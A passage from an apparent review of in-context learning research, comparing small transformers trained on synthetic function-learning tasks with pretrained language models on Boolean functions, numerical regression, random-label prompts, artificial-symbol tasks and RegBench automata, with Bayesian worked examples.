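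| Delimiters | None, or always the same | Vary from prompt to prompt |
| Labels | Numbers without outside meaning | Words with meanings from pretraining |
| Instructions | None | Often describe the task |
| Size | Often under 10 million weights | Billions of weights or more |

Only the difference in the last row is purely one of scale. Mao and colleagues warn that most studies use transformers with fewer than six layers, so their conclusions may not hold for larger models. TabPFN-3.5 somewhat reduces this worry, since it has 220 million weights, about 23 times as many as Garg and colleagues' transformer. The other differences are structural and would remain even if researchers trained a much larger model on many more function-learning prompts.

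Some structural differences are easy to study within the framework. Researchers can correlate the inputs, as Letey and colleagues did, or add delimiters. The difference in training objective is also smaller than it first appears. If a document happened to be a list of $k$ input-output pairs, its log-probability under a language model would be

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(x_i \mid \text{earlier pairs}) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{earlier pairs}).$$

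The second sum is the function-learning objective for outputs with probabilities. Next-token prediction includes this objective but also requires predicting the inputs. The outputs would usually contribute little to the loss. In a list of 100-token film reviews with one-word labels, only about 1% of the scored predictions would be labels, and few documents are lists of this kind.

The lack of a fixed function is harder to deal with. A news article may contain a quotation, then election results, then a paragraph of history, and no single $f$ relates its inputs to its outputs. So text has no definite task distribution $D_{\mathcal{F}}$, and no Bayes-optimal predictor to compare the model with.

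The meanings of words can make a task much easier. For example, a language model given a medical table can use the column names as well as the numbers. Rezaee's review found language models competitive on tables when there are very few labelled rows. It also cites Bordt and colleagues, who showed that some of these successes can't be distinguished from memorisation of the benchmark.

These differences also affect what researchers find inside the models. In language models, they have found "task vectors", internal activations that encode the task in a prompt. Inserting a task vector can restore a model's ability to do the task when the demonstrations have shuffled labels. In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried methods for extracting such vectors on Garg and colleagues' regression transformers. Some methods didn't apply because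 they read the vector from a separator token, such as an arrow, and the regression prompts have none. Others did apply but didn't preserve the model's accuracy.

Saglam and colleagues also had to change the test, because shuffling labels is unsuitable for regression. They disrupted in-context learning with prompts longer than any in pretraining instead, and this change may explain part of the failure. Their own method, which learns how much weight to give each attention head, worked for both kinds of model. Language and regression transformers may therefore encode tasks in broadly similar ways, but a method developed on one kind can fail on the other.

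### Language models on Boolean functions

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, tested both kinds of model on the same problems. Their functions take a string of bits and return 0 or 1, so a language model can read the inputs as text. They first trained networks from scratch in the style of Garg and colleagues. The table gives percentage accuracy on the last point of the prompt. The LSTM is an older type of network without attention, and the feedforward network trains separately on each prompt's demonstrations.

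| Function class | Points in prompt | Transformer | LSTM | Feedforward network | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions of 28 bits | 70 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 |
| Three conjunctions joined by "or", 28 bits | 100 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 80.4 |
| Thresholds on integer-weighted sums, 20 bits | 70 | 86.4 | 84.6 | 90.6 | 70.0 |
| Parity of 2 bits out of 10 | 140 | 53.7 | 51.1 | 100.0 | 81.7 |

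A conjunction returns 1 only if certain bits have the required values. A parity function returns 1 if an odd number of the relevant bits are 1. Transformers' failure on parity is surprising because there are only 45 ways to choose 2 relevant bits out of 10. A transformer that stored all 45 functions and selected the one consistent with the demonstrations would be nearly perfect, so the demonstrations contain enough information and training must have failed to find this solution. When every prompt began with a short sequence of examples that uniquely identifies the function, transformers learned parity functions too.

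They then tested models pretrained on text. In one experiment, they froze the weights of GPT-2 and trained only new input and output layers. On conjunctions, this model did better than nearest neighbour but worse than a fully trained transformer. It also learned to apply the nearest-neighbour rule almost perfectly, using attention heads that picked out the most similar earlier input. A frozen transformer of the same size with random weights did little better than chance, so pretraining on text had produced mechanisms that are useful for learning functions.

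In the most direct test, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B received the bits as text, with an instruction to predict the last label but no hint about the function class. The test used 100 different functions for each number of demonstrations. All three models did at least as well as nearest neighbour on inputs of up to 7 bits, and GPT-4 still did slightly better than it at 15 bits.

Bhattamishra and colleagues argue that the models must be learning from the demonstrations, since there are $2^{128}$ Boolean functions of 7 bits. That figure overstates the difficulty, because the functions they used were of much simpler kinds. There are only $3^7 = 2{,}187$ conjunctions of 7 bits, as each bit can be required to be 1, required to be 0, or ignored. The models did have to use the demonstrations to find the right conjunction, but they may already have had the general concept from pretraining.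 Short inputs also repeat often. If inputs are uniformly random, about 80% of 5-bit queries and 32% of 7-bit queries will already have appeared among 50 demonstrations. The 15-bit result is the most informative because inputs of that length rarely repeat, and the models' advantage was smallest there.

### Language models on numerical regression

Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave 12 language models regression problems as text. Each prompt listed the features and output of 50 examples, followed by the features of a query. In one problem, the output depended linearly on one of three features. The table shows the mean absolute errors over 100 datasets.

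| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Always answering 0 would give an error of about 40. Linear regression has some error here because the researchers rounded the inputs to two decimal places. With weights drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, rounding the query alone causes an average error of about 0.125, so Claude 3 Opus was close to the best possible accuracy. Its wins over random forests and gradient boosting are less impressive, since those methods approximate a straight line with steps, and the researchers used them with default settings.

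The language models also did well on nonlinear functions. One function that the researchers invented for the study, to reduce the chance that it had appeared in pretraining, was

$$y = x + 10\sin\left(\frac{5\pi x}{100}\right) + 10\cos\left(\frac{6\pi x}{100}\right).$$

Eight of the ten most accurate methods on this function were language models. But on the outputs of randomly initialised neural networks, language models generally beat only simple rules such as predicting the average. Garg and colleagues' much smaller transformer did well on random neural networks after pretraining on that class. A prior in language models that favours trends and waves over the outputs of random networks would explain this contrast, but the experiment didn't measure their prior. Akata and colleagues later tried to estimate such a prior for newer models and found it hard to do reliably.

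Vacareanu and colleagues asked some models to explain their predictions, and the explanations sometimes didn't match the numbers. The models' accuracy is still good evidence that language models can fit new numerical functions, but their explanations don't reliably show how they do it.

### What random labels reveal

The strongest early evidence against applying the framework to language models was Min and colleagues' finding that random labels in the demonstrations barely reduced accuracy. If a model were fitting a function to the demonstrations, wrong outputs should ruin the fit. Later in 2022, Kang Min Yoo and colleagues found that the effect of correct labels varied widely with the task and the experimental setup. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found that predictions almost always depend on the labels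 in the prompt and that models can learn truly novel tasks, but struggle to fully overcome preferences from pretraining.

Insensitivity to random labels is weaker evidence against the framework than it seems, because a Bayesian learner with a strong prior would also show it. Suppose a model gives odds of 999 to 1 that "positive" has its usual meaning rather than the reverse, and expects 20% of labels to be wrong. Each label that fits the usual meaning multiplies the odds by 4, and each one that contradicts it divides them by 4. Among 16 random labels, about half fit each meaning, so the evidence roughly cancels and the model still favours the usual one. If the labels are consistently reversed, five demonstrations bring the odds to about even, and more would make the reversed meaning more likely.

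Random labels mostly test the strength of the prior, while reversed labels test whether the model can learn a new mapping. Kossen and colleagues' finding about lasting preferences is harder to reconcile with Bayesian function learning, because a Bayesian learner gives up any preference after enough contrary evidence, provided it initially gave the alternative some probability.

The evidence is also mostly against the idea that language models learn in context by gradient descent. In 2023, Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi compared in-context learning in the language model LLaMA-7B with gradient descent on the same demonstrations. The two methods responded differently to the order of the demonstrations and changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. A gradient step on all the demonstrations at once adds up their contributions, so order has no effect. Most language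 models can be sensitive to order because each position attends only to earlier ones. The result counts against gradient descent as an account of in-context learning in language models, but a model can learn functions in context with a different algorithm.

### Is in-context learning learning?

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) reports the largest recent test, which covers GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks, with 1.89 million predictions per model. Most of the tasks are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a string contains a certain pattern or whether a sequence of moves solves a maze. The inputs use artificial symbols, so the models can't rely on the meanings of words.

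De Wynter gave the models up to 100 demonstrations. Some prompts contained only the demonstrations, some added a description of the task or random words in its place, and some asked for step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought). Each task had five test sets, one from the same distribution as the demonstrations and four increasingly far from it. De Wynter also mislabelled 5% of the examples, so a model that has learned the task can score at most 95%.

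The table gives each model's best accuracy, in percent, across all prompts. The last column gives the accuracy of the best of three conventional methods, where the study included them.

| Task | GPT-4o | Mixtral | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 95 | 95 | 87 |
| Check the result of stack operations | 92 | 76 | 72 |
| Decide whether the number of zeros is even | 90 | 83 | 95 |
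| Check whether one string reverses another | 77 | 55 | 72 |
| Check whether moves solve a maze | 61 | 60 | – |
| Compute a vending machine balance | 20 | 20 | – |

The result on zeros is compatible with the transformer's failure on parity in Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments, where it had to infer from the demonstrations which bits were relevant. In the zeros task, all the bits are always relevant, and some prompts state the rule.

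Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations and usually peaked at 50 to 100. Prompts with random words in place of the description gave much lower accuracy at first, but nearly caught up as demonstrations were added. Bayes' rule explains why instructions might matter less as demonstrations accumulate. A description shifts the odds between possible tasks once, while each demonstration shifts them again. Function-learning experiments leave out instructions, but this may matter little for long prompts, at least on tasks like these.

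Performance declined as the test inputs moved away from the distribution of the demonstrations. The decline was about three times as steep with chain-of-thought prompts as with demonstrations alone, although it varied a lot between tasks. Accuracy also differed greatly between tasks in the same category in the theory of computation. A simple machine with a fixed number of states can find the pattern and check the maze, but the models' best average accuracies on these two tasks differed by 31 percentage points.

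de Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one. This verdict depends on a demanding definition, under which a learner must keep its error low for every distribution of demonstrations and test inputs. The definition resembles Naim and colleagues' distribution-independent in-context learning, which even their small regression transformers failed to achieve. It is much stricter than Garg and colleagues' definition.

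The comparison with conventional methods also gives those methods an advantage, because they trained on 2,000 examples per task while the language models had at most 100 in the prompt. The best prompts still did better than the conventional methods on every task where the two were compared, except the one about zeros. The language models date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and expects them to do better. The study's design is therefore more useful today than its accuracy figures, which are little guide to how current models perform.

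### Inferring a concept from text

The function-learning framework doesn't explain why training on ordinary text should produce in-context learning. Xie and colleagues offer an explanation in which the model infers the hidden concept behind a prompt. In their account, as Mao and colleagues describe it, each document has its own concept, which is the set of transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between unobserved states and produces tokens along the way. In short biographies, for example, a name may lead to a nationality and then to an occupation.

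To predict the later tokens of such a document well, a model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones. Next-token prediction therefore trains the ability that few-shot prompts rely on, even if no pretraining document contains labelled pairs.

A few-shot prompt still looks unlike any of those documents. It contains transitions from input to label, from label to delimiter, and from delimiter to the next input, and the last two are rare in ordinary text. These rare transitions can push the model towards the wrong concept. Suppose a prompt pairs names with nationalities, and each label is 50 times as likely under the "nationality" concept as under the "occupation" concept. If the delimiter is 4 times as likely under "occupation", each demonstration still favours "nationality" by a factor of 12.5, and three demonstrations favour it by almost 2,000. If the delimiter were 100 times as likely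 under "occupation", each further demonstration would make the model more confident in the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues therefore need assumptions that keep delimiters from outweighing the evidence from the labels.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, developed a related account using the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC guarantee gives a number of examples sufficient to keep the error below a chosen level with a chosen probability. Wies and colleagues assume that the pretraining distribution is a mixture of hidden tasks. Under mild further conditions, they prove that a modest number of demonstrations lets a model with fixed weights perform one of these tasks, even though the prompt looks very different from the pretraining data. They conclude that in this setting in-context learning is more about identifying a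 task than learning it.

A rough calculation shows why identifying a task takes so few demonstrations. Suppose there are a million equally likely tasks, and each demonstration favours the true one over every rival by a factor of 10. After eight demonstrations, the rivals together are about a hundredth as probable as the true task. By contrast, a linear function of 20 variables takes 20 noiseless demonstrations to determine. This may be why two translated words are enough for a translation prompt, while prompts about unfamiliar functions need dozens of examples.

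Both accounts cover the change in format between pretraining and prompt, which the function-learning framework leaves out. But they explain less about tasks that were not in the mixture, such as the function that Vacareanu and colleagues invented. The evidence for them is also limited. Mao and colleagues note that work in this tradition relies on synthetic data or pure theory, and that how language models retrieve concepts has yet to be studied.

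### Inferring a distribution over strings

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the controlled experiments of the function-learning framework, but the model has to infer a probability distribution over strings instead of a function from inputs to outputs. The prompts contain strings from an unknown artificial language, and the model must predict every next symbol. Function learning is the special case in which every string is an input followed by its output and only the output counts towards the loss.

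The RegBench benchmark generates each language with a random automaton of 4 to 12 states. In each state, the automaton picks one of up to four allowed symbols at random, outputs it and moves to the state that the symbol determines. A prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, and the test automata never appear in training. Several symbols may be valid continuations, so the model has to learn probabilities, and which symbols are valid depends on the earlier part of the string. Function-learning prompts with a single correct number as the answer have neither feature.

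The choice of problem changes which networks look capable. The LSTM was about as accurate as the transformer on Bhattamishra and colleagues' Boolean functions, but on RegBench, transformers clearly outperformed all nine other architectures, including the LSTM. Most of those nine did worse than a method that counts which symbols had followed the last few symbols, except when the training set was very large. A researcher who studied only Boolean functions could wrongly conclude that attention adds little to in-context learning.

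No efficient method is known for computing the Bayes-optimal predictor on RegBench, so Akyürek and colleagues compared the transformer with simpler predictors. The 3-gram model, for example, finds earlier places in the prompt where the last two symbols occurred together and counts which symbols came next. If "nh" has been followed by "a" three times and by "c" once, it gives "a" a probability of about 75%. To compare two predictors, the researchers added up the absolute differences between their probabilities and halved the total, which gives a distance between 0 and 1.

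| Compared with the 12-layer transformer | Distance |
|---|---|
| Small network that combines counts for one, two and three symbols | 0.16 |
| 3-gram model | 0.21 |
| Method that tries to reconstruct the automaton | 0.31 |
| True probabilities | 0.36 |

Some of the transformer's distance from the true probabilities is unavoidable, since no predictor can identify the language from the first few symbols. The other distances suggest that the transformer mainly combines counts of short sequences. In a smaller transformer, the researchers found an attention head that carries out the first step of this by attending to the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols. However, they could partly recover the automaton's current state from transformers' internal activations, so transformers may do more than count.

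They then tested the finding on natural language by adding attention heads of this kind, with a fixed attention pattern, to language models with 340 million parameters. This reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, by up to 6.7%. Few results from artificial in-context learning problems have been tested so directly in language models. But RegBench still shares a basic simplification with function learning, because a single automaton generates each entire prompt and pretraining contains only such prompts.
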